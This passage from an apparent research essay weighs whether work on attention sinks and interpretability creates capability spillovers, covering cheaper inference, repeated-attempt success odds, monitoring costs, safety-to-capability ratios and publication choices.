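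### Does a cheaper model count as a more capable one?

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe general capabilities in terms such as accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. By that definition, a method that halves the cost of running a model without changing its answers has no capabilities externality. Many engineering uses of sinks are of this kind, so the definition would exclude much of what people worry about.

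Cheapness can turn into ability. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and a program can recognize a correct solution, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, halving the cost per attempt allows two attempts on the same budget and raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to 51%. Cutting the cost to a quarter allows four attempts and raises the chance to 76%. The benefit is smaller when attempts fail for the same reason or nobody can tell which answer is right. Cheaper generation also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, because the model generates many answers during training.

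Making a model cheaper to run changes its risk even if its abilities stay the same. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* breaks risk into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. A cheaper model may be no more hazardous in any single conversation, but more people can run more copies of it, which increases exposure. It makes sense to count lower running costs as a form of spillover and report them separately from accuracy.

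Safety work can also become cheaper. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect developers to include more safety features if those features cost less, and a second model that monitors the first is one such feature. But if the same improvement halves the cost of both models, the monitor still accounts for the same share of the total cost. The developer may also spend the savings on more copies of the main model. The balance shifts toward safety only if the improvement helps monitoring more than ordinary use, or if the developer chooses to spend the savings on monitoring.

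The definition can also become too broad. A comment on Soares's interpretability post calls any effective alignment research powerful capability research "almost by definition", because being able to steer a powerful system is itself a capability. By that definition, successful safety research always produces spillover. But a model that reliably refuses to help with an attack has become safer, even if this also makes it a more valuable product. A claim about spillover is informative only if it is clear whether the gain is in what the model can do, what it costs, how fast developers can improve it, or how well it follows instructions.

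### Setting the benefit against the spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, and advise especially cautious researchers to aim for almost no capability gain. A ratio, taken literally, is a poor guide to small projects. PC1 bypass has a capability gain of about zero, so its ratio would be enormous even if it did very little for safety. Its demonstrated benefit is to SAEs, and better SAEs are several steps from preventing an accident. Reporting the safety benefit and the capability gain as two numbers is more informative.

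The comparison also depends on the goal. A commenter on *Request* wants alignment to advance faster than capabilities, which is different from delaying AI as long as possible. A paper that brings safety work forward by six months and capabilities forward by one would meet the commenter's goal. Someone who values every month of delay for other reasons, such as time to pass laws, could still decide that the lost month outweighs the gain in safety work.

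Another commenter there suggests estimating each effect of a project separately. In the commenter's example, a project would use up some time if it failed, bring aligned AI a tenth of the way closer if it succeeded, and have a 20% chance of producing evidence that leads regulators to slow AI down. Such estimates are uncertain, and the commenter warns of wishful thinking. But they account for the possibility that safety research can also slow capabilities, which a simple count of spillovers leaves out.

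Many more people work on improving models than on making them safe, so a general finding may reach far more engineers than safety researchers, and engineers may use it first. But a finding usually makes less difference in a crowded field, where someone else would probably have made it soon. This second point applies better to work on outliers, because engineers have their own strong reasons to study them. Early use by engineers would be more worrying if only safety researchers had been looking for an explanation and it turned out to make training much cheaper.

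Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for limiting the most dangerous capabilities while speeding up the most helpful ones. By this standard, improvements based on sinks are poorly targeted. A smaller KV cache makes both a tutoring program and a program that searches for software flaws cheaper to run. A better SAE is more selective, since its direct use is to study a model, although the people studying the model may be trying to improve it.

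Some researchers want interpretability to improve models. Potts wants the field to seek methods with a clear path from analysis to such improvements. Soares, who fears what better models could do, would treat the same success as a reason to keep the research private. They could disagree about whether to publish even if they agreed on every measurement in the sink literature.
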